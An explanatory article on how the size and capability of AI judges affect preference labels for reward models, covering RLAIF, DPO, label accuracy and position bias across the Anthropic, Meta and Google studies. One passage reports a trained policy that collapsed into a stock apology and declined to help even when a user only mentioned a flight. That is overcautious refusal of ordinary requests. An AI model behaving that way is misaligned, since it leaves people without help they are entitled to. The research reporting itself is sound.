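# How the size and capability of an AI judge affect preference labels for training reward models

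## How an AI judge's choices become a reward model, and how label quality is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. Developers use it late in the training of a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is itself trained on preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark the better response. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces them with another language model, called the judge.

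A team that takes the second route usually has many unlabeled pairs and must decide how large a judge to pay for. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, estimated that labeling one pair of summaries with OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, against 67 cents for a human label. At that rate, labeling 100,000 pairs with GPT-4 would cost about $6,000. A smaller judge costs less but probably gets more labels wrong, and the team needs to know how many more and whether this makes the reward model worse. Lee and colleagues think that even a very large judge need not be prohibitively expensive, because it labels the pairs once, before the policy's training starts, and isn't needed after that.

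### From one pair to a trained policy

In the Google procedure, a language model might judge which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. The prompt starts with instructions, which may define coherence, accuracy and coverage. It then gives the post and the two numbered summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The judge assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software keeps only the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to sum to one. If the judge gives 0.56 to "1" and 0.14 to "2", the rescaled figures are 0.8 and 0.2. In a variant, the judge first writes out its reasoning, and the software adds that text to the prompt before asking for the choice.

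The software then asks the judge again with the summaries swapped, because judges, especially small ones, tend to favor a position. Suppose B, now first, gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4. The judge has chosen the first summary both times, but it favored that summary more strongly when it was A. A's two figures, 0.8 and 0.4, average 0.6, so the pair's soft label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Swapping cancels the position bias, but a judge that responded only to position would end at 0.5 on every pair, and its labels would carry no information about which summary is better.

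The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to all scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

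If the label is a plain "A is better", training minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and this loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A soft label calls for a loss with two terms. Write p for the label's probability that A is better and d for the gap r(A) − r(B):

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, which gives a score gap of about 0.4 for p = 0.6 and about 2.9 for p = 0.95. When the judge is unsure, the reward model is therefore trained to score the two responses only slightly apart, so it learns some of the judge's confidence as well as its choices. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

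In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without it, the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-N sampling is another way to use a reward model, and it needs no further training. The policy writes N responses and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

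Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under the penalized objective has a known form: the starting policy's probability for a response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Solved for r, this says that a response's score equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where π is the probability of the response under the trained policy and π₀ its probability under the starting policy. In the gap between two scores the prompt term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

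loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

When the judge prefers A to B, DPO training makes the policy more likely to produce A relative to B. The effect is strongest on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A DPO experiment can therefore test whether a judge's labels lead to a good policy, but it produces no separate reward model to examine.

### Label accuracy and its ceiling

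Lee and colleagues compute label accuracy by converting each soft label into a choice of the more probable response and counting how often that choice matches a human one, so random guessing scores about 50%. A label of 0.51 counts the same as a label of 0.99.

The top of the scale is harder to determine because people disagree. The Google study reused summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). On one well-studied subset, the hired labelers in that earlier work agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs.

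Take 75% as a round figure, and suppose that each person picks the truly better summary with probability h, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability h² + (1 − h)². Setting this to 0.75 gives h of about 0.85. Now let a judge be right with probability a, again independently. Its measured accuracy against one person's labels is

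ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If the reference labels are right 85% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%, of the time. In general, measured agreement is (1 − h) + a(2h − 1), where a is the judge's true accuracy and h is the accuracy of the reference labels. When h is 0.85, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.7 points to measured agreement.

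The rate depends on the pairs. Agreement among the OpenAI researchers ran from about 65% on the most difficult comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached 95% where they had talked the cases over. The formula gives these measured accuracies:

| Two people agree on | Implied h | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of pairs | 0.77 | 66% | 72% | 77% |
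| 75% of pairs | 0.85 | 71% | 78% | 85% |
| 80% of pairs | 0.89 | 73% | 81% | 89% |

All of this assumes that the judge's and annotators' mistakes are independent, meaning that, given which response is really better, a human mistake on a pair doesn't make a judge mistake more likely. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, derive the formula for any number of categories and add a covariance term for cases where independence fails. If the judge and annotators both wrongly favor longer answers, for example, the term is positive and measured accuracy rises with no gain in true accuracy. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as a reference annotator who is right 85% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 85%. Ambiguous pairs also inflate measured accuracy, because both people and judges make more mistakes on them.

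Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check on human labels. If labelers and researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 72% agreement implies that each is right 83% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers should match a researcher's choice on 78% of pairs. The measured figure was 77%. This is reassuring about mistakes peculiar to one labeler, but the check would hardly reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

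*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, under the same independence condition, one can solve the formula for the judge's true accuracy if the human error rate is known. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of h. Measured agreement of 78% implies a true accuracy of 90% if h is 0.85, and of 97% if h is 0.80.

When label accuracy stops rising with judge size, the reference labels may be as much the cause as the judges. Against labels with h of 0.85, nearly perfect judges would level off at 84%, so a plateau at 70% needs some other explanation. Real gains are also hard to see close to the ceiling. An improvement from 90% to 95% true accuracy raises measured accuracy by 3.5 points, and each measurement on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

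The choice of test pairs matters for the same reason. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that, on conversation turns labeled independently by five people, an AI judge matched the winning label more often when more of the five agreed. On the quarter of the data where all five agreed, the judge's two-way verdicts scored 0.93. Some of that rise would appear even if the judge were equally accurate on every turn, because the human labels are less noisy where people agree. Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence. They compare their best judge's 78% with the 73–77% human agreement from the OpenAI study and conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. The comparison favors the judge, because the human figures come from pairs without that filter.

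### Size and capability

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, can be a small part of the total. A model with 200 billion total parameters and 20 billion active ones needs as much memory as a dense 200-billion-parameter model, but does roughly as much computation per token as a dense 20-billion-parameter model. The total count therefore matters to a team short of memory, while the active count is the better guide to how much computation each label takes.

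Neither count alone determines how well a model judges. Newer models often outperform older ones of the same size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks carried out as requested, makes it more likely to apply the criteria in the prompt. All the judges in the Google study were instruction-tuned. The wording of the prompt also matters. On summaries, the same large judge scored between 69.8% and 78.0% depending on the prompt.

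Training a model specifically to judge can outweigh a large difference in size. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer, which is easier than choosing between two open-ended responses. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, went from 50.2% to 98.1% after training on labeled examples of the task. JudgeLM-33B, an older model built for evaluation and more than 50 times as large, reached 65.4%, although it may have lost points because its scores from 1 to 10 had to be converted into right or wrong. The gain from training was smaller on material less like the training examples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in the training data, the small model rose from 65.9% to 82.0%, while a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family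 scored 95.3% without this training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the one good response out of four. A trained 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.1, ahead of the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5) acting as judges. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini led the small model by 89.8 to 77.6. Size still mattered when other things were close to equal. Two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the Llama 3.1 family scored 72.8 at 8 billion parameters and 76.1 at 70 billion. An experiment that compares judges from different families, generations or training recipes therefore measures the effects of much more than size.

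### Label accuracy, reward model accuracy and policy quality

Because the purpose of better labels is to train a better policy, experimenters also measure reward model accuracy and policy quality. Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out human preference pairs on which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Experimenters usually report policy quality as a win rate, the share of prompts on which evaluators prefer one policy's response to another's.

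Label accuracy, reward model accuracy and people's preferences between the resulting policies can rank two sets of labels differently. Lee and colleagues had the same judge label the same summaries with two prompts. The more detailed prompt gave more accurate labels (78.0% against 76.1%) but a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%), yet people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. This is one comparison of two policies, and they warn against generalizing from it. The measures also differed when they compared these AI labels with human labels. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate (79.3% against 74.2%), but the two resulting policies tied.

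Larger samples show that the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results it produces depends on how one uses the model. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of responses picked by best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the weakest produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between policy quality and the accuracy of reward models that write out their verdicts. Those accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. But a stricter score, which also measured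 whether the written reasoning was coherent, had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on the same models.

A reward model's accuracy is only loosely connected to policy performance, partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in policy training and a few help. Weighting mistakes by their harm usually improved the correlation with policy performance, though it could remain weak. It also matters whether mistakes are random or follow a pattern. A second reason, which Liu and colleagues stress, is that training changes what the policy writes. The reward model's accuracy was measured on responses from before that training, but the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that were rare or absent in the labeled pairs.

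## Judges near the lower limit: Anthropic's size comparison and Meta's 7B and 30B labelers

A judge can be so weak that its labels are no better than coin flips, or worse. Two early experiments used judges close to that limit. The first comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful replies without human labels on harmfulness. A language model would choose the less harmful of two responses by following a short list of written principles, the "constitution". Before relying on such a judge, they tested whether models could make these choices at all and how much size mattered.

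### Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters

The test had 438 questions, each a conversation ending in two possible replies that the researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. About half came from an older set that had become too easy, with models choosing the better reply well over 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder questions, mostly about subtle harms. In some, the better reply engages with a delicate subject and the worse one avoids it. The rankings reflect the researchers' own judgment, which other people don't always share. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, cites an average human score of 75% on the older set.

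The models answered in multiple-choice form, and their accuracy rose with size. Asking for written reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting) significantly improved the larger models' accuracy, and averaging the probabilities from five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. Bai and colleagues compared these judges with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The reward models were still more accurate than the judges at 52 billion parameters, but the trend suggested that larger judges would match them. With 438 questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to show a broad rise with size but too large to settle small differences such as the gain from averaging.

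For training, the judge labeled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness. Its prompt contained worked examples and one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each pair. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with 135,296 human choices about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. Soft labels, which use the judge's probabilities, gave much better results than plain choices. This was probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers the judge rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

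When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave the response it had argued for a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the reward model from learning the judge's overconfidence. Without the limit, the trained policy gave more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favors the AI labels, because the evaluators had instructions to prefer non-evasive replies, while the people who supplied the older labels had no such instructions. It also did not vary the judge's size. Bai and colleagues compared sizes only on label accuracy, and did not train separate reward models on labels from small and large judges.

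### Two LLaMA judges, followed through to the policy

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta and two University of California campuses, took that further step in *RLCD*. They used the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released that year. Both were base models, trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions. Their prompts included no worked examples, unlike those for Anthropic's judge.

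For each of about 40,000 conversations, the LLaMA model wrote two responses and then judged them, using Anthropic's 16 principles for harmlessness and a one-line instruction for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from LLaMA-7B in every run. But the larger model also wrote the pairs it labeled, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a larger judge.

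The researchers tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's earlier project. To estimate label accuracy, they trained another reward model on human choices and counted how often the judge's labels matched that model's preferences.

| Judge | Task | Label accuracy | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Helpfulness | 56% | 60.6% |
| 30B | Helpfulness | 66% | 66.2% |
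| 7B | Harmlessness | 44% | 35.6% |
| 30B | Harmlessness | 46% | 45.7% |

The helpfulness scores understate true accuracy because the human labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 pairs. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would match the crowdworkers' labels only that often. On those assumptions, the two helpfulness scores correspond to true accuracies of roughly 71% and 82%. These estimates are rough because the sample mixed helpfulness with harmlessness and Anthropic suspected that it was unrepresentative.

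### How a reward model scores below chance

On harmlessness, the reward model had learned to prefer, with some consistency, the responses that people rejected. Noise can't explain its scores, because random mistakes by the judge or the human annotators pull measured accuracy towards 50% and never past it. Position bias has the same effect if the better response is equally likely to come first or second. Sampling error can't explain the 35.6% either, since the standard error on 2,000 pairs is about 1.1 points.

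Training can magnify a slight tendency of this kind. If a judge chooses the more harmful response on 56% of pairs, with no other pattern in its mistakes, a reward model trained on enough of those pairs learns to score harmful responses higher. It may then rank nearly every new pair wrongly. The fall from 44% accuracy in the labels to 35.6% in the reward model in the 7B run fits this account, though the two figures come from different pairs and different reference labels. On helpfulness, the same process would have raised accuracy, from 56% in the labels to 60.6% in the reward model.

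Yang and colleagues suggest several causes. A small base model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the response that matches it. Several of Anthropic's principles also ask for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, which may be another cause. When someone wants help with a crime, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. This conflict is so strong that in Anthropic's earlier paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, reward models trained only on helpfulness choices scored far below chance on harmlessness choices, and vice versa. The human labels may have added to the problem, because Bai and colleagues thought they favored evasive replies, while some of the principles warn the judge against responses that are preachy or overreact.

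Adding Anthropic's worked examples to the prompt raised the harmlessness reward models to 40.6% with the 7B judge and 57.0% with the 30B judge, so part of the 30B judge's difficulty was with the form of the task. The 7B judge remained below chance even with examples.

An easier test at Anthropic had given similar results. Models had to tell harmful conversations from ethical ones in a set of 254 that both a crowdworker and a reviewer had rated at one extreme or the other for harmfulness. Yang and colleagues concluded from the published chart that a model needed well over 10 billion parameters, as well as examples in its prompt, to beat chance. Weaker models scored about 50%, rather than clearly below it.

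### Why the 30B judge still reduced harmful outputs

Even without examples, the 30B judge's labels produced a less harmful policy. Yang and colleagues didn't compare that policy directly with untrained LLaMA-7B. Instead, they compared each with a third policy, trained by their own method, and GPT-4 chose the less harmful response. The untrained model won 21.1% of these comparisons and the policy trained with the 30B judge won 39.7%. In the 7B experiment, the untrained model won 17.2% and the policy trained with the 7B judge won 15.2%, so GPT-4's choices showed no improvement from that judge's labels. Human ratings followed the same pattern.

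How can a reward model that is wrong on more than half of the test pairs improve a policy? Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels may contain errors or biases. That can hardly be the whole explanation. The extra reward model they had trained on human choices gave the 30B judge's policy an average harmlessness score of 0.98, against 0.26 for untrained LLaMA-7B. If the human labels had simply pointed the other way, it should have scored the policy lower. (It shouldn't carry too much weight, since it gave the 7B judge's policy 1.11, and the researchers found that policy fairly ineffective when they read its outputs.)

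A likelier explanation is that the reward model had to make different kinds of judgments on the test pairs and during the policy's training. The responses in the test pairs came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models and were often close in quality. During training, the reward model scored the outputs of a raw 7B model, which probably included many crude failures. It could score those correctly and still get most of the closer comparisons wrong.

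In the run with worked examples, the mismatch was reversed, with the 30B reward model agreeing with people more often (57.0%) but the policy collapsing into a stock reply. It said that it was sorry and wasn't sure how it could help, even when a user had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples caused this by dealing only with harmlessness, which weakened the principles' emphasis on helpfulness.

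### Labels by construction

Their own method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), needs no judge. It works as follows:

1. The software makes two copies of a prompt. Just before the point where the assistant's reply begins, it adds a short note to each, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" in one copy and "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the other.
2. The language model writes one response to each copy.
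3. The software marks the response to the positive prompt as preferred, whatever it contains.
4. A reward model learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the policy as usual.

In one of the team's conversations, a user wants to make a damaging accusation against someone. Under the ordinary procedure, LLaMA-7B wrote two responses that went along with this and then, as judge, gave them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. The reward model would have learned little about harm from these labels. With contrasting prompts, the same model wrote one response that called the accusation a bad idea and another that encouraged it.

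The labels are still noisy, because a model doesn't always follow the note. Measured against the reward model trained on human choices, the labels for harmlessness were 54% accurate at 7B and 60% at 30B, and those for helpfulness were 68% and 74% accurate. In all four cases they were more accurate than the judge's labels at the same size. The resulting reward models scored 52.4% at 7B and 55.9% at 30B on harmlessness, both above chance, and 64.4% and 66.7% on helpfulness. On helpfulness, the advantage over the judge shrank to half a point at 30B.

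These label accuracies come from different pairs, so the method's advantage might come from the pairs rather than from how it labels them. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by having the LLaMA judge relabel the contrasting pairs. They trained a policy on each set of labels and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Task | 7B: construction / judge | 30B: construction / judge |
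|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 / 14.0 | 54.6 / 45.4 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 75.8 / 24.2 | 53.2 / 46.8 |
| Helpfulness | 86.3 / 13.7 | 47.3 / 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 / 11.2 | 36.4 / 63.6 |

LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse response on request, but it couldn't reliably tell afterwards which was which, so using it to relabel the pairs made the labels much worse. At 30B, the judge's labels were about as useful as labels based on which response was written to be better, and on story outlines they were more useful.

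The outline result is the least certain. No people took part in the relabeling test, and GPT-4 and people disagreed about outlines elsewhere in the study. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the 30B judge's labels with the ordinary procedure over the 30B RLCD policy 64.1% of the time, while human annotators slightly preferred the RLCD policy.

### How far apart the two responses are

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Each response has a true quality, and the judge perceives each quality with some random error. If the true gap between two responses is g and the error on each has standard deviation s, the judge chooses correctly with probability

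P(correct) = Φ(g / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio of gap to error determines the result, as these values show:

| True gap g | Accurate judge (s = 1) | Noisy judge (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 76% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% |

A judge with three times the error needs three times the gap in quality between responses to reach the same accuracy, so there is no single minimum size for a useful judge. A small model may be good enough when one response is plainly better, but even a much larger one may be close to guessing when two responses from the same policy differ only slightly. Differences in preference training are usually this small because the standard procedure samples both responses from the same prompt.

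Constructed labels avoid the judge's error but depend on how well the prompts separate the responses. Suppose the true qualities also vary with a standard deviation of 1. If both responses come from the same prompt, a judge with s = 1 labels 75% of pairs correctly. In the team's simulation, it was right on only 52.8% of close pairs, those with a gap of at most 0.2. When contrasting prompts moved the two average qualities 3 units apart, constructed labels were right on 57.4% of equally close pairs, because the response from the positive prompt was still more often the slightly better one. However, contrasting prompts produce few close pairs, so the reward model has fewer examples of fine distinctions to learn from. A strong judge can provide those examples by labeling close pairs correctly, which may be why judge labels became competitive at 30B.

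The model leaves out systematic error, so it can't produce a score below 50%. Its separation of 3 units would make about 98% of constructed labels correct, so it is also far larger than anything LLaMA seems to have achieved. But the model does explain why a judge's usefulness changes with the pairs it labels. The 7B and 30B labelers were base models from 2023, prompted without examples. Their results don't carry over to the small judges of 2026, which follow instructions far better, or to small models trained as judges on human labels.

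Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) later used an even simpler way to construct preference pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two models of different sizes answer each prompt and marked the larger model's response as preferred. They started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had spent about $10,000 to score responses with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their version, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the preferred responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses.

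The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Geng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels using DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. On these pairs, GPT-4o's labels brought no overall benefit over the size rule. The policy averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks with the size rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, up from 57.2 before training.

They also varied the gap in quality, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training made the policy worse in two pairings, one with the 72-billion model's responses chosen over the 32-billion model's and one with them chosen over the 14-billion model's. In both, the rejected responses were much better than anything the policy could write, and Geng and colleagues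 suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behavior.

Constructed labels have their own systematic weakness, because the reward model or policy learns any consistent difference between the two responses, including unintended ones. For this reason, Yang and colleagues kept their paired prompts as similar as possible. They also removed many mentions of politeness after finding that the policy soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Geng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by labeling responses with three bold headings as better than responses with two. The policy's average rose from about 6 headings per response before training to 81 afterwards.

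## Google's comparison of three PaLM 2 judges

Meta's larger model wrote the pairs it labeled, so better judging may not explain all of its better results. Lee and colleagues at Google changed only the judge, in a study that has become the standard reference on judge size. They gave the same pairs of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2, a language model family Google released in 2023, and compared the labels with human ones. They then used labels from the smallest and largest judges to train reward models and policies, and asked people to rate the policies' summaries.

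### Three judges, one set of summaries

The three versions are Extra-Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L). Lee and colleagues don't give parameter counts, so their results show that accuracy rises with size but not how fast. None of the three had gone through reinforcement learning.

The pairs came from OpenAI's collection of about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. To measure label accuracy, Lee and colleagues drew a random 15% of the training pairs and kept those with confident human labels, which left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. Each label is the average of the judge's answers when shown the two summaries in either order.

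| Judge | Label accuracy | Chose the same position in both orders | Position favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |
| S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |

Accuracy rose by 11.1 points from XS to S and by 4.2 from S to L. With about 3,500 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 points, so chance can't explain either gain. The second gain may be smaller because of diminishing returns, or because S is closer in size to L than to XS.

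Better prompts improved accuracy much less than larger judges did. On summaries, the best prompt, with detailed criteria and written reasoning, made L only 1.9 points more accurate than a one-line instruction did. Moving from S to L gained about twice as much, and moving from XS to S almost six times as much. On Anthropic's dialogue pairs, the best prompt raised L's accuracy from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpfulness and from 69.4% to 72.1% for harmlessness.

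A poor prompt could still cancel the advantage of a larger judge. With eight worked examples in its prompt, L's accuracy fell to 69.8%, 4 points below S. Accuracy also fell when Lee and colleagues used more computation, having L write 16 different chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results. It was 76.2% at the least random sampling setting and 72.8% at the most random. They suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning than always taking the most probable next token. Anthropic's researchers had found a slight gain from averaging five samples, so averaging doesn't have the same effect for every judge and task.

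Lee and colleagues chose the prompt by testing it on L. XS might have done better with a simpler prompt, and if so, the table overstates the effect of size alone.

### How position bias lowers accuracy

On more than half of all pairs, XS chose the second summary in both orders. In any single order, its choice on such a pair depends on position, and it is right half the time if the better summary is equally likely to come first or second. Write f for the share of these pairs and c for the judge's accuracy on the rest:

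accuracy = (1 − f)c + f/2

The same formula applies to averaged labels if the strengths of the judge's two answers on these pairs contain no information about quality. Solving for c gives 79% for XS, 80% for S and 84% for L. On that assumption, almost all of the difference between XS and S comes from pairs where XS followed position.

XS may still have been worse than S at judging content, because it gave a stable answer on only 44% of pairs, probably the easiest ones, while S did so on 79%. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumption. If the averaged labels were right on 60% of the position-driven pairs, c would be 66% for XS and 77% for S.

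Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of two summaries prevents a constant position bias from changing which summary the label favors. Suppose that a judge's preference for summary A, measured in log-odds, is q based on content alone, and that whichever summary comes first gets a bonus of b. The judge gives A a probability of σ(q + b) when A comes first and σ(q − b) when it comes second. The average of the two is above 0.5 exactly when q is positive, whatever the value of b.

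Position bias weakens the label even when the two orders are averaged. With q = 1 and no bias, A gets 0.73. With b = 3, A gets 0.98 in one order and 0.12 in the other, which averages to 0.55. Training on that label pushes the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.2 instead of 1.

Real judges are unlikely to add the same bonus every time, and averaging the two orders doesn't cancel the part that varies. Written reasoning may make this worse, because Bai and colleagues found that a judge tends to give a response a probability close to 1 after writing an argument for it. If XS's reasoning favors the second summary both times, A might get 0.01 and then 0.98. The average of 0.495 makes B the preferred summary, but such a small margin is almost no evidence that B is better.

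Software that keeps only the verdicts loses even more information. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, points out that pairs with reversed verdicts become ties, so any real preference on them is lost. Google's method keeps the probabilities and can recover some of that preference.

Averaging over both orders also prevents a more harmful error. If a data file always listed one model's summaries first, a judge that favored the first position would favor that model's style, and a reward model could learn to do the same.

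The swap doesn't affect biases that depend on content. A judge that favors long answers, for example, will favor them in either position. Larger judges don't reliably avoid such biases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that among Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones favored their own responses less. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-5 had the strongest bias towards related models, favoring responses from an older GPT-4 by 11 points.

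### Position bias in later judges

The PaLM 2 figures come from one model family and one prompt. Later studies also find the worst position bias in small models, although the models' generation matters too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and measured how often the verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped. The rate was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-4B was more consistent than Llama 3 8B despite being half its size.

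*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias differently, as how far the win rate of the response in a given position is from 0.5. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. On this scale, Google's figures are about 0.08 for L, 0.09 for S and 0.27 for XS. Some judges that reason at length before answering still had a noticeable bias. The study had predicted values below 0.05 for three such judges, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that low.

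A low value on this scale can be misleading, because a judge that sometimes favors the first position and sometimes the second may average out near zero. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* modestly favored the first position, but they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the positions were swapped. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B favored the first position most.

Among 2026 models, the most severe position bias seems to be confined to very small ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges which of two responses had more of some quality, such as clarity or detail. The two smallest judges, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, picked response B about 80% of the time, including after the responses were swapped. The team left both out of its main comparisons but kept the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

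PaLM 2's position bias fell steeply from XS to S but little from S to L, and multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through options A to D and measured the difference between each model's best and worst scores. Averaged over four prompt styles, the difference was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 3.8 for the 32-billion one. It was no smaller for a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (6.6) or GPT-5.2 (4.4).

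A team can check a candidate judge for position bias without human labels by having it compare a few hundred of the team's own response pairs in both orders. If the judge often changes its preference when the order is swapped, many of its labels will probably carry little information. A low rate of changes is less conclusive, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

### From labels to reward models

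Lee and colleagues next used XS as the judge for a full training run, which they call "same-size" because the policy was also a PaLM 2 XS model. The reward models were XS-sized too. The judge was the instruction-tuned version, while the starting policy had been fine-tuned to write Reddit summaries. The rest of the setup followed the run with L as judge. They report no reward model or policy trained on S's labels.

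| Stage | XS as judge | L as judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 62.7% | 78.0% | 15.3 |
| Reward model accuracy | 66.4% | 74.2% | 7.8 |
| Policy's win rate over the baseline | 68% | 71% | 3 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 59% | 0 |

The baseline is the starting policy before any reinforcement learning. In the table, most of a large judge's advantage appears to be gone by the time the policy is trained. There are good reasons to expect some narrowing, but the rows are less comparable than they look.

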